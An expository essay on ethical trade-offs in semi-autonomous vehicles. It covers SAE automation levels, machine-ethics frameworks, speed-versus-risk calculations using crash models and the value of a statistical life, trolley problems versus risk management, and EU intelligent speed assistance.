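# Ethical trade-offs in semi-autonomous systems: from driver aids to driverless cars

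## What semi-autonomous systems decide, and why that is an ethical matter

A semi-autonomous system makes some decisions itself, while a person sets, supervises or can override others. Most of the familiar examples are in cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, emergency braking stops the car when the driver has not, and newer systems steer, change lanes and in some places drive with nobody at the wheel. Here, "decide" means only that the system selects one action where it could have selected another, whether or not it thinks.

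A car is driving along a street with a row of parked vehicles at the kerb. A child could step out between two of them, and a driver would see the child late. The car can stay at 30 miles an hour or slow to 20, which would add about eleven seconds over 300 metres. On nearly every trip no child appears, and slowing down has no visible benefit. Still, staying at 30 saves the occupant time while putting most of the danger on someone else. A choice that gains on one value by giving up some of another is a trade-off decision. Most of the ethical questions about semi-autonomous systems concern decisions on about this scale, although the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram must hit either five people or one, is better known.

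Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether an autonomous vehicle should accept near-certain, expensive damage to avoid a slight chance of hurting someone, and whether national standards should settle such trade-offs. Any answer needs both the risk, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, and a weight for how much that risk counts against a minute or a dollar. A car that passes a row of parked cars at 30 applies some such weight, even if no one wrote it down.

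### Who chose the speed

The usual terms for dividing the work between driver and machine come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sets out six levels of driving automation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes an equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. A project to revise the ISO text began in August 2023.

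| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver, who is already driving |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of the two tasks | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver, who also supervises the system | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System, under set conditions | System | A person, when the system asks or the vehicle plainly fails |
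| 4, high driving automation | System, under set conditions | System | Nobody: the system can stop safely by itself |
| 5, full driving automation | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | Nobody |

On the street with the parked row, a Level 0 driver chose the speed, and would still choose it with ordinary cruise control switched on. SAE International classes ordinary cruise control as Level 0 because it holds the speed the driver set and does not respond to anything outside the car. Adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1, responds chiefly to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. It cannot recognise every kind of event and may not respond to a line of parked vans beside the lane, so if the car ought to slow there, the driver has to slow it.

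Level 2 is less obvious. The standard borrows a division of driving into three kinds of effort: strategic (whether and where to go), tactical (such things as overtaking and choosing an appropriate speed) and operational (split-second corrections of wheel and pedals). Levels 1 and 2 automate only operational work. So on paper, choosing a speed to suit the street remains the driver's job through Level 2, even though the driver may not touch the pedals for miles.

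At Level 3 the system takes over the tactical work as well. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues one. That may be enough time for a lane closure the car detects early, but not for a child who steps out two car lengths ahead, so the system, and ultimately the people who built it, determine how fast the car is going when it reaches that point. Those people also choose the conditions in which the feature works, which the standard calls the operational design domain. The standard's examples for Level 3 are mostly motorways and traffic jams rather than residential streets. According to a footnote in the standard, a manufacturer may set these limits for business reasons, such as revenue and risk management, as well as technical ones.

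While a Level 4 system is driving, everyone in the car is a passenger. They may be able to ask the car to stop, but they have no part in deciding how fast it passes the vans. Level 5 is no different on this street, because it removes only the limits on where the system can drive.

The levels in the table show whom the designers expected to decide, not who is to blame or whether that person is paying attention. SAE International describes the levels as technical rather than legal, and the manufacturer assigns one according to what it designed the feature to do, not by measuring it on the road. A driver who stops watching the road to look at a phone while adaptive cruise control runs still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Similarly, the design of a Level 3 car still relies on the person in the driver's role to take over, even if that person has fallen asleep.

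### A disputed word

The standard avoids the word "autonomous" and lists it as a deprecated term. According to the standard, robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but popular usage broadened it until it meant little more than "automated". In law, autonomy means self-governance, which even the most advanced driving system lacks because it runs algorithms and obeys its users' commands. An engineer who works on the standard repeated the point about self-governance to SAE Update (2022), the association's magazine. "Semi-autonomous" is not on the list by name, but it fits poorly with the standard, which allows no fractional levels such as 2.5 and no "partial" Level 4.

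In May 2020 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms use, told reporters to avoid "semi-autonomous" because it implies that the cars can drive themselves, and to write "partially automated" instead. The car-news site The Truth About Cars counted this as a win for clarity in *The Great Self-driving Revolution Gets a Language Check* (2020). So did Waymo in *New AP Stylebook Guidance Clarifies Language We Use About Self-Driving*, though it runs driverless taxis and gains from a sharp line between its own cars and other makers' driver aids. The carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also objects to the word, but for a different reason. Its *Defining Vehicle Automation* points out that "semi-autonomous" could mean a car with adaptive cruise control or one with a far more capable system.

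These are good reasons to keep the word "semi-autonomous" out of advertisements. A buyer who believes that the car partly drives itself may watch the road less closely. The word is still useful in ethics, and stating a car's SAE level removes most of the ambiguity. The levels alone leave out much of what matters, because they cover only features that drive on a sustained basis. Emergency braking acts for a moment, so SAE International excludes it, along with lane-keeping assistance and every system that only warns. A device that stops a driver from exceeding the speed limit fits the scheme badly, and a software agent that spends money or edits files on someone's behalf does not fit it at all. "Semi-autonomous" covers all of these systems, since each can make a decision that a person would otherwise have made.

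### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave when their actions affect people, and how people should build them to behave that way. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 *AI Magazine* article titled "A Question of Responsibility", where he argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. Even cruise control, which is hardly intelligent, embodies values. On the street with the row of parked cars, it holds the speed the driver set without taking the child's safety into account.

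The philosopher James Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent. The weakest is the *ethical impact agent*, which Moor later defined as one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Nearly every device qualifies, including ordinary cruise control and a wristwatch that helps its owner get to work on time.

An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built safety into it. Moor gives cash machines and aircraft autopilots as examples. Suppose engineers give a speed controller a rule to drop to 20 beside parked vehicles. The controller has no representation of a child or of harm, and it slows only because the rule's conditions are met, but the engineers had a child in mind when they wrote the rule.

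An *explicit ethical agent* works from general principles or rules of conduct. Moor explains in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that it adjusts or interprets these to fit various kinds of situation. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as people do, and no car is close to being one.

It is harder to say whether any speed controller is an explicit agent. A controller might estimate the chance of hitting a pedestrian and the delay at each possible speed, weigh the two, and pick the speed with the best total. This looks like applying a principle case by case, but the engineers fixed the weights in advance, and the controller cannot assess whether they are right. It seems fairer to call it an implicit agent, though the line is not sharp, and Moor allows that a machine can be of more than one kind. He thought that building explicit agents would be extremely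 difficult without a better understanding of ethics, machine learning and cognition.

Moor's kinds describe the inside of the machine and leave out the person who might be watching it, who is an essential part of a semi-autonomous system. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen took that person into account in *Moral Machines* (2009), which places machines on two axes. One is autonomy, or how far the machine acts without direct human control, and the other is sensitivity to ethically relevant facts. A machine low on both has only *operational morality*, meaning that its designers and users are entirely responsible for the values it serves. A machine further along the axes has *functional morality*, meaning that it can itself assess some of the morally significant features of a situation and respond to them. A machine can also be high on one axis and low on the other. An autopilot has a good deal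 of autonomy and little sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has the reverse.

Ordinary cruise control has operational morality, with little autonomy and little ethical sensitivity. A controller that detects a pedestrian and slows down is slightly more sensitive, since it responds to the fact that matters, though not to the reason it matters. On the street with the row of parked vans, the worrying case is a car that drives itself with nobody watching and ignores the vans. Cruise control that ignored them would be less worrying because a driver would still be there to respond.

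This sort of sensitivity need not involve deliberation. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Allen (2010) observed that there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an act, so built-in dispositions are an essential part of moral agency. Russell and colleagues similarly argued that where a moral standard takes too long to compute in a safety-critical situation, designers may need an approximation that is faster to compute, and that writing such simplified rules for a car will probably take both ethicists and computer scientists. A habit of slowing beside parked vehicles is one such disposition. The moral thinking happens months earlier, when somebody decides how strong the habit should be and how much delay customers will tolerate.

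Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already written in *Affective Computing* (1997) that the greater a machine's freedom, the more it will need moral standards. In Wallach and Allen's terms, a machine that gains autonomy should also gain ethical sensitivity. Her remark is a maxim about design rather than a finding about machines in use, but it suggests a testable claim.

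### What "more autonomy" can mean

One view is that ethical issues grow as autonomy grows. Another is that they are worst in the middle, where person and machine share control. Both assume that ethical issues arise before full autonomy, and that assumption needs checking. In a loose sense it is trivially true, because by Moor's definition even a wristwatch can have an ethical impact. A stricter version worth testing is that a system well short of full autonomy already trades one person's safety against somebody else's time, comfort or money, through its code or its settings.

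The claim about growth depends on a measure of autonomy, and the SAE levels are a poor one. SAE International says the levels are names, not ranks, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Each level also combines two separate things, the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet they have far fewer ethical choices to make than a Level 2 car in a busy town.

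"More autonomy" can mean at least three things, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

Greater autonomy can mean that a system makes more kinds of decisions. A system that controls speed may also take over steering, then lane changes, then decisions about when to overtake. In a fleet of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles, software may also choose the route and the destination. Each addition creates a new trade-off. For example, a car that changes lanes to save its occupants a minute imposes on the driver behind.

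More autonomy can also mean longer periods without human attention. At Level 2 the driver should never stop supervising, at Level 3 a request to take over may come at any time, and at Level 4 the passenger may sleep. But the amount of human attention does not always match the level. A Level 4 prototype on a public road usually has a test driver who watches it and steps in when necessary, and SAE International still classes it as Level 4 because its makers designed it to operate at that level. The software makes as many decisions as it would without the test driver, but the safety of people outside the car depends heavily on whether that employee is paying attention. Russell and colleagues singled out the transfer of control between automated navigation and a human as a promising subject for research.

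Finally, it can mean that the person has less power to override the system. Up to Level 3, the system must hand over control as soon as the person asks. From Level 4, a designer may build in a delay or rule out human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International gives the example of cars travelling at high speed in a tight convoy, where a passenger who asks to drive may have to wait until the system has steered the car out of the convoy, because a human driver might not manage such small gaps safely. The delay protects the passenger and everyone nearby, but it reduces the passenger's authority over the car.

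Systems at the bottom of the scale can also reduce the driver's power to override. For example, an otherwise ordinary car might have a speed limiter with no off switch. The limiter makes only one kind of decision, and the driver must still watch the road the whole time, but the driver can't overrule that decision.

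## Choosing a speed: safety against trip time

A driver using cruise control trades safety against trip time by choosing a single number. Suppose she has 20 km to go on a motorway with a limit of 110 km/h and can set the system to 100 or 110. At 110 she reaches her exit about a minute sooner, but somebody is slightly more likely to die on the way. Ordinary cruise control holds whatever speed she picks, so only she can weigh the minute against the danger.

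### How risk rises with speed

A faster car takes longer to stop, and it hits harder if it doesn't stop in time. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, makes both points in *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019).

A car's stopping distance is its reaction distance plus its braking distance. The car keeps its speed while the driver notices a hazard and reaches for the brake, so the reaction distance is proportional to speed. The braking distance grows with the square of speed, because the brakes must remove the car's kinetic energy, which grows at the same rate. A car moving at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a steady deceleration *a*, therefore travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops.

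This example assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 100 km/h, a car travels 42 metres during the reaction time and 55 metres under braking, so it stops in 97 metres. From 110 km/h, it needs 113 metres. If a van has broken down 97 metres ahead, a car doing 100 km/h stops just short of it, but one doing 110 km/h hits it at about 53 km/h.

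Automation can shorten reaction time, but it can do little about braking distance or other people's behaviour. Noah Goodall noted in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that a loaded articulated lorry needs eight seconds to stop from 100 km/h. To travel in complete safety, a vehicle would have to predict what everything around it will do for about that long, which is impossible in traffic. Some risk would remain even with perfect sensors and hardware, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

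To estimate how speed affects the number of deaths, researchers compare crashes on the same roads before and after a change in speed. The best-known result is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson presented in his 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*. If the mean speed on a road changes from V₀ to V₁, the model multiplies the number of fatal crashes by (V₁/V₀)⁴. The exponent is 3 for fatal and serious crashes together, and 2 for all crashes that injure someone. As a rule of thumb, a 1% rise in mean speed increases fatal crashes by about 4%, according to the *Speed Management Tool* from the Global Road Safety Facility, a fund hosted by the World Bank. Deaths rise a little faster than fatal crashes, because a faster crash also tends to kill more people.

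Nilsson took his exponents from the laws of physics. Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, checked them against 526 estimates from 115 studies in his 2009 report, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*. According to ONISR (2019), the French government's road-safety observatory, he found exponents of 4.1 for fatal crashes and 4.6 for deaths on rural roads and motorways. In towns they were 2.6 and 3.0. The urban figures are much less certain, and the 95% confidence interval for urban deaths includes zero.

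More recent estimates are higher. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, gathered studies of changes to speed limits or their enforcement, using data from after 2000. They left out studies of speed humps and chicanes, since these alter the road as well as the speed. Their best estimates of the exponents were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes.

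They also fitted an exponential model, which multiplies deaths by *e* to the power 0.08 × (V₁ − V₀), with speeds in km/h. The effect in this model depends on the difference between the two speeds, while in the power model it depends on their ratio. In the power model, slowing from 90 to 60 km/h cuts deaths by the same proportion as slowing from 30 to 20, but in the exponential model it cuts them by a much larger proportion. Both models fitted the data very well.

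These estimates are uncertain at motorway speeds. Those for deaths rest on only 18 results, and the results from the fastest roads imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues call implausible. They therefore reran the analysis with starting speeds of 95 km/h or less, and that more conservative analysis gave the exponent of 5.5. The exponent also seems to vary with the starting speed, as Elvik had examined in 2013, so no single number is right for every road. An exponent of 4 for deaths on a motorway is at the low end of the recent evidence.

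The power model also describes the mean speed of all traffic, whereas cruise control sets the speed of one car. To see whether the difference matters, Elvik and colleagues re-analysed three Australian studies that compared cars in crashes with other cars at the same places. A driver's chance of crashing varied with their own speed along a curve of the same shape, perhaps slightly less steep. The Australian researchers had not controlled for the kind of driver, though, and people who drive fast may take other risks too.

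Elvik and colleagues found no sign that modern driver aids have weakened the link between speed and death, and suggested that the aids may even have strengthened it. For example, a driver in an old car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h. With stability control and emergency brake assistance, the same driver may just avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. The data behind this suggestion are limited, but if it is right, better driver aids make the choice of speed matter more.

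### Twenty kilometres at 100 or 110

The driver covers the 20 km in 12 minutes at 100 km/h and in 10 minutes and 55 seconds at 110 km/h, so the higher setting saves about 65 seconds.

If crashes involving cars at 100 km/h on this road kill 5 people for every billion kilometres those cars drive, counting people inside and outside the car, a 20 km trip at that speed carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a death. If the risk rises with the fourth power of speed, driving at 110 km/h multiplies it by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. This adds about 4.6 in 100 million to the chance of a death, or roughly one extra death in every 22 million such trips.

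To compare the seconds with the deaths, the driver needs a common unit. The US Department of Transportation, which has to make similar comparisons when it pays for roads, uses money. Its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80 and a statistical life at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. The Department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives a newer value for a statistical life, $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The calculation here uses 2024 dollars throughout so that the values for time and life are comparable. The newer value would add only about two cents to the cost of the risk.

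A statistical life is a way of adding up small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose. The figure is not a price for killing someone. Goodall (2016) made this point in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* about the official value at the time, $9.4 million, and added that most people would not consult it when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners.

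At the 2024 values, the 65 seconds saved are worth 40 cents to a driver travelling alone, and the added risk costs 64 cents, so she should set the cruise control to 100. This assumes a death rate of 5 per billion kilometres. If the rate is 2, the added risk costs only 25 cents and she should choose 110. Both rates are assumptions, chosen as plausible for a motorway. Below about 3.1 deaths per billion kilometres, 110 is the better choice.

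The other assumptions matter too. In the table below, 1.52 is the Department's average number of people in a car.

| Assumed deaths per billion km | Effect of speed on deaths | People in the car | Value of time saved | Cost of added risk | Better speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exponent of 4 | 1 | 40 cents | 64 cents | 100 km/h |
| 5 | Exponent of 4 | 1.52 | 60 cents | 64 cents | 100 km/h, narrowly |
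| 5 | Exponent of 5.5 | 1 | 40 cents | 94 cents | 100 km/h |
| 2 | Exponent of 4 | 1 | 40 cents | 25 cents | 110 km/h |
| 2 | Exponent of 5.5 | 1 | 40 cents | 38 cents | 110 km/h, narrowly |
| 2 | Exponential model | 1 | 40 cents | 67 cents | 100 km/h |

The purpose of the trip can also change which speed is better. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a higher federal value of $28.20 an hour for personal travel between cities. At that value, with 1.52 people in the car, the time saved is worth 78 cents, and 110 km/h is the better choice by this calculation even at 5 deaths per billion kilometres. However, the calculation leaves out injuries, fuel and vehicle damage, which all count against the higher speed.

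So the better setting depends on a death rate the driver does not know and on official values she has probably never seen. The calculation can still rule out higher speeds, because each step up saves less time and adds more risk. Going from 110 to 120 km/h saves 55 seconds and, at 5 deaths per billion kilometres, adds 6.1 in 100 million to the chance of a death. Even at the lower death rate, the time saved and the added risk are each worth about 33 cents, and any further increase in speed costs more than it saves.

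### The 65 mph limit

Governments make the same trade when they set speed limits. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, but not on urban ones. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* treats the change as a natural experiment. It estimates how much speeds and deaths rose in states that adopted the higher limit, then calculates the travel time gained for each additional death.

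In states that chose the higher speed limit, speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that about 125,000 hours were saved for each life lost. They reasoned that these states must have valued the hours more than the lives, so the money value of those hours is an upper bound on what the states would have given up to save one life. They estimated this upper bound at $1.54 million, though The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002) less accurately presented the figure as what a person is statistically worth.

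The Department of Transportation values time at $21.80 an hour and a statistical life at $13.7 million, which in effect equates one life with about 628,000 hours, or nearly 72 years. The states that raised their speed limits gained 125,000 hours, a little over 14 years, for each extra death, about a fifth of what today's official values would require. Drivers like the lone driver in the 20 km example gain about 392,000 hours for each extra death at the higher assumed death rate, which is still too few, and about 980,000 at the lower one, which is enough.

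There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the study. If speeds rise by 4%, the fourth-power rule predicts about 17% more fatal crashes, only half the increase in deaths that Ashenfelter and Greenstone found. Their 2002 working paper gave an even smaller rise in speed, 3.5%, for the same 35% rise in fatality rates. The fastest drivers may have sped up by much more than the average, or something else may have changed on those roads as well. Inferring what states valued from what they did is also shaky, because it assumes that officials had a fair idea of how many people would die, which economists were still working out fifteen years later.

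### Whose time and whose life

The calculations so far value every minute equally and every death equally. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of time as a percentage of hourly income. Because it uses average incomes, a banker's minute counts the same as a cleaner's on the same kind of trip. A carmaker could instead tune an automated system to what its own customers would pay to save a minute. Its expensive cars would then drive faster than its cheap ones, and people outside the expensive cars would face more danger because the occupants were rich.

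The more serious problem is that the driver gets all of the 65 seconds saved but bears only part of the added risk of death. Suppose also that half of that risk falls on people outside her car. At 5 deaths per billion kilometres, her own share of the risk costs 32 cents and the time she saves is worth 40 cents, so if she considers only herself, she will choose 110 km/h. But the full risk costs 64 cents, so she should choose 100 km/h. Elvik similarly concluded in a 2009 report, in general terms, that speed limits are necessary because drivers who are free to choose their speed are unlikely to produce the best outcome.

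Goodall approaches the same problem through the work of Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk. Hansson distinguishes those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it, and asks how far these groups overlap. When the driver passes a man changing a tyre on the hard shoulder, she has chosen the speed setting and benefits from the minute it saves. The man is exposed to the risk from her speed but gains nothing from it, has no say in the setting and cannot find out what it is.

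She might reply that he is a driver too, and that tomorrow he will impose the same risk on her. That is a fair answer between motorists who drive similar distances at similar speeds. It is weaker if the man is a recovery worker who spends every day on the hard shoulder, and it fails for a child in a residential street who does not drive.

Automation can also redistribute risk in ways few drivers would think of. Goodall describes a 2014 patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Each shift is tiny, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and people in small cars slightly more. This seems unfair to Goodall, even if it is legal, because nobody consented to the transfer. He allows that the public might accept it if the makers explained openly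 how the software distributes risk and why.

### Trolley problems and ordinary driving

Much of the debate about the ethics of automated cars has concerned the trolley problem rather than the choice of speed. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it. In a typical version with a car, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop. The car can stay on course and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

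Goodall objects that real driving is rarely like this. A trolley case has two options, each with a certain outcome. A real car could swerve partway, so that the child might get far enough clear to survive. It also has to act on uncertain estimates, such as a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is empty. Whether it should change lanes involves ethics, but it isn't a choice between two certain deaths. Goodall also worries that critics can dismiss the whole subject by pointing out, correctly, that trolley cases are far-fetched.

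He proposes risk management instead. For each possible action, the designer adds up the risks of all the bad outcomes and compares the totals, much as in the 20 km example. After a crash, investigators could inspect the figures to see why the car acted as it did, and the maker could change any values that turned out to be wrong. The method also always recommends an action, whereas strict rules may conflict or lead a car to take absurd risks to comply with one of them. In Goodall's example, a car programmed to avoid hitting other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a collision when it could have braked and had only a minor one.

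Goodall acknowledges that risk management has weaknesses. Totals hide who gains and who loses, as with the truck and the small car. The value of a statistical life suits small risks spread over many people but gives the wrong answer when one person is almost certain to die, so he suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A sensible-looking rule can also discriminate by accident. If a car kept a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because crashes with them do more damage, a larger share of its crashes would be with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

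In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich also wanted ethicists to study mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a limited view or turning across oncoming traffic. Designers need specific answers for these situations, which arise so often that small differences in how a car behaves have large effects. He added that trolley cases call for a moral answer, although people who disagree may need a political one.

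The 20 km trip is routine, and nobody faces a choice between lives on any one drive, but it illustrates the point about scale. Suppose a default setting or a user-selected driving style leads a million drivers to make this trip at 110 km/h instead of 100, each of them 500 times a year. The higher speed would save about 9 million hours a year and, with the assumed 5 deaths per billion kilometres, add about 23 deaths.

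Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, are harsher, calling the trolley problem unsolvable by construction. They say it draws attention away from decisions engineers actually make, such as whether to fit a cheaper sensor when a better one would substantially improve the car's decisions. They also argue that existing law already forbids a car to rank people by age or social status, so designers are not free to choose whom to kill. That argument works against versions that compare a child with a pensioner, but it doesn't apply to the tunnel case, where the difference is whether a person is inside or outside the car.

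Goodall accepts part of a good defence of trolley cases. He thinks they bring out people's intuitions and catch mistakes in a general rule. For example, a car that always minimises harm might have to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. It would hit the rider with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Most people would find this unfair, a problem that ordinary crash statistics would not have revealed. So either the rule is wrong or the car should ignore helmets.

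Geoff Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, went further and argued that it doesn't matter whether trolley cases ever happen. They isolate one moral question, as a laboratory experiment isolates one variable. A principle found this way may still apply when outcomes are uncertain.

Keeling seems right about this, and such a principle is relevant to the cruise control example. The figure of 64 cents gives equal weight to the driver's death and to the death of the man on the hard shoulder. Perhaps it should not, since she chose the speed and he did not. Crash data cannot settle that question. One way to think about it is to make both deaths certain and ask which of the two people should bear the harm, as in a trolley case. Any answer will be controversial, because respondents in the surveys Goodall cites strongly disagreed about how much risk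 passengers should accept to protect pedestrians. Besides a principle about whose death counts for more, the driver still needs the death rate, the exponent and the value of her time to choose between 100 and 110.

### Does obeying the speed limit settle it?

The driver might say that it isn't her job to weigh travel time against deaths, because the government already did that when it set the limit at 110 km/h, and she drives at the limit.

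The people a driver's speed puts at risk had some say in the speed limit, at least if they could vote, but none in her cruise control setting. A public limit therefore partly addresses Hansson's concern about who decides. It also stops each driver from choosing a speed by counting only her own share of the risk.

But a limit is a maximum. Both 100 and 110 are legal on her road, so obeying the law doesn't determine which speed she should choose in the 20 km example. Drivers also don't simply match the posted limit. When the American limit went up by 10 mph, average speeds rose by only 2.5 mph, so many people must have been exceeding the old limit or stayed below the new one.

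The limit can also be wrong, or at least debatable. Elvik and colleagues note that France and Sweden have lowered the limit on rural two-lane roads from 90 to 80 km/h, while Denmark, Hungary and Israel have raised limits on some roads. A French driver who kept doing 90 after the change was breaking the law, although she was no more dangerous than before. If she had thought 90 acceptable because the government had weighed safety against trip time, she would now have to think it unacceptable for the same reason. That is a good argument for obeying the new limit, but relying on the limit makes her a poor judge of how dangerous 90 is.

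Goodall answered the broader argument that programmers can simply make an automated car follow the law. He used the philosopher Patrick Lin's example of a fallen branch blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. A sensible driver checks for oncoming traffic and goes round the branch, but a car that obeys the letter of the law waits until somebody clears it. Legislators could write an exception, but they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" in terms a computer can apply, and do the same for thousands of other situations. Speed is an easier case because a limit is already a number, but drivers often have a legal duty to go slower in bad conditions, and they must judge how much slower.

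Ordinary cruise control does not ensure that the driver stays within the speed limit. A system that enforces the limit needs a way to determine it, and its designers have to decide whether the driver can override the system.

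## Speed assistance: a machine that holds the driver to the limit

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) determines the speed limit on a road and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required it in every new car in the European Union since July 2024. Several American states are introducing a stricter version for drivers convicted of extreme speeding. A car with ISA is hardly autonomous, since the driver still steers, watches the road and picks any speed up to the limit. But ISA can act against the driver's wishes, unlike ordinary cruise control and unlike some newer driver aids that exceed the limit by design.

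### Finding the limit and responding to it

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. A car can find the limit by reading road signs with a camera, looking up its position on a digital map, or both. In a test on public roads, it must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. The test counts only undamaged, uncovered signs in clear weather. A system that barely passed could be wrong for 1,200 km a year in a car that covers 12,000 km. A system also need not handle limits that change with the weather or the time of day, and may assume the most common conditions instead.

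The carmaker chooses how the car responds when the driver goes over the limit.

| Response | When it starts | When it stops, at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds; at a steady speed, sound after 3 to 6 seconds, sooner for a bigger excess | Sound stops after 5 seconds |
| Flashing light, then a stiffer or vibrating accelerator pedal | The same | Pedal returns to normal after 12 seconds |
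| Stiffer pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | After 20 seconds |
| Automatic slowing | Within 1.5 seconds | When the driver overrides it or switches it off |

To slow automatically, the car cuts engine power and may also brake gently. The Commission capped the length of the warnings to avoid annoying drivers, so a driver who puts up with five seconds of beeping can go on speeding, usually without hearing it again until she drops below the limit or reaches a lower one.

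The driver can override automatic slowing by pressing the accelerator harder. Carmakers are not allowed to make her floor the pedal to do so unless she has chosen that setting. The slowing function resumes once she is back at the limit, enters a lower one or takes her foot off the pedal for more than six seconds. She can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car, so a driver who dislikes ISA has to switch it off on every trip.

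### How many crashes it might prevent

In *Intelligent speed adaptation*, Carsten and Tate (2005) estimated what would happen if every vehicle in Britain had ISA. They compared an advisory version, which only displays the limit and gives reminders, with a voluntary limiter that the driver can turn off and a mandatory one that she cannot. They assumed that each 1 km/h change in average speed changes the number of injury crashes by 3%, then used the fourth-power rule to estimate fatal crashes.

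| Version | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% | 18% |
| Voluntary limiter | 10% | 19% |
| Mandatory limiter | 20% | 37% |
| Mandatory limiter that also lowers the maximum for bends, bad weather and other hazards | 36% | 59% |

In these estimates, a car that gives advice and one that slows itself down have almost the same benefit, as long as the driver can refuse. Carsten and Tate assumed that a voluntary limiter would have half the benefits of a mandatory one, because drivers in earlier trials had changed their speed half as much with it. Their totals are also higher than those of two other British researchers, Perrett and Stevens, who in 1996 predicted that the most advanced version would reduce injury crashes by 16%, compared with Carsten and Tate's 36%. Perrett and Stevens counted only crashes classed as speed-related. Carsten and Tate replied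 that speed plays some part in every crash, which seems right because a faster car needs more distance to stop and hits at a higher speed.

Carsten and Tate left longer journey times out of their cost-benefit analysis because they regarded time saved by speeding as an "illegal benefit". This followed British government policy on road-safety schemes, but it lowers the estimated cost of ISA and assumes that the speed limits are right.

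To see how drivers use an override, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008, *Executive Summary of Project Results*) fitted 20 Skoda Fabias with voluntary speed limiters, which drivers could override by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator. They collected complete data from 79 drivers in and around Leeds and in Leicestershire. Each drove one of the cars for six months, with the limiter off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last.

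With the limiter on, drivers covered less of their distance above the limit on every type of road except those with a 20 mph limit. The highest speeds fell much more than the average speed. Once the limiter was off, drivers mostly went back to their old speeds, although there were signs of a lasting effect on the highest speeds on 70 mph roads. Men overrode it more than women, younger drivers more than older ones, and people who had said they intended to speed more than people who had not. So the drivers a limiter would have slowed most tended to override it more often.

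Tate and Carsten (2008), in *Implementation Scenarios*, used the trial data to forecast crashes in Britain from 2010 to 2070. If drivers adopted ISA by choice, there would be 10% fewer fatal crashes, or about 15,400 over the 60 years. If the government promoted stronger versions and made one of them compulsory in 2045, there would be 26% fewer, or about 43,300. The difference was especially large on 30 mph roads, where serious and fatal crashes would fall by 5% in the first scenario and 25% in the second. Pedestrians and cyclists would also benefit from these reductions.

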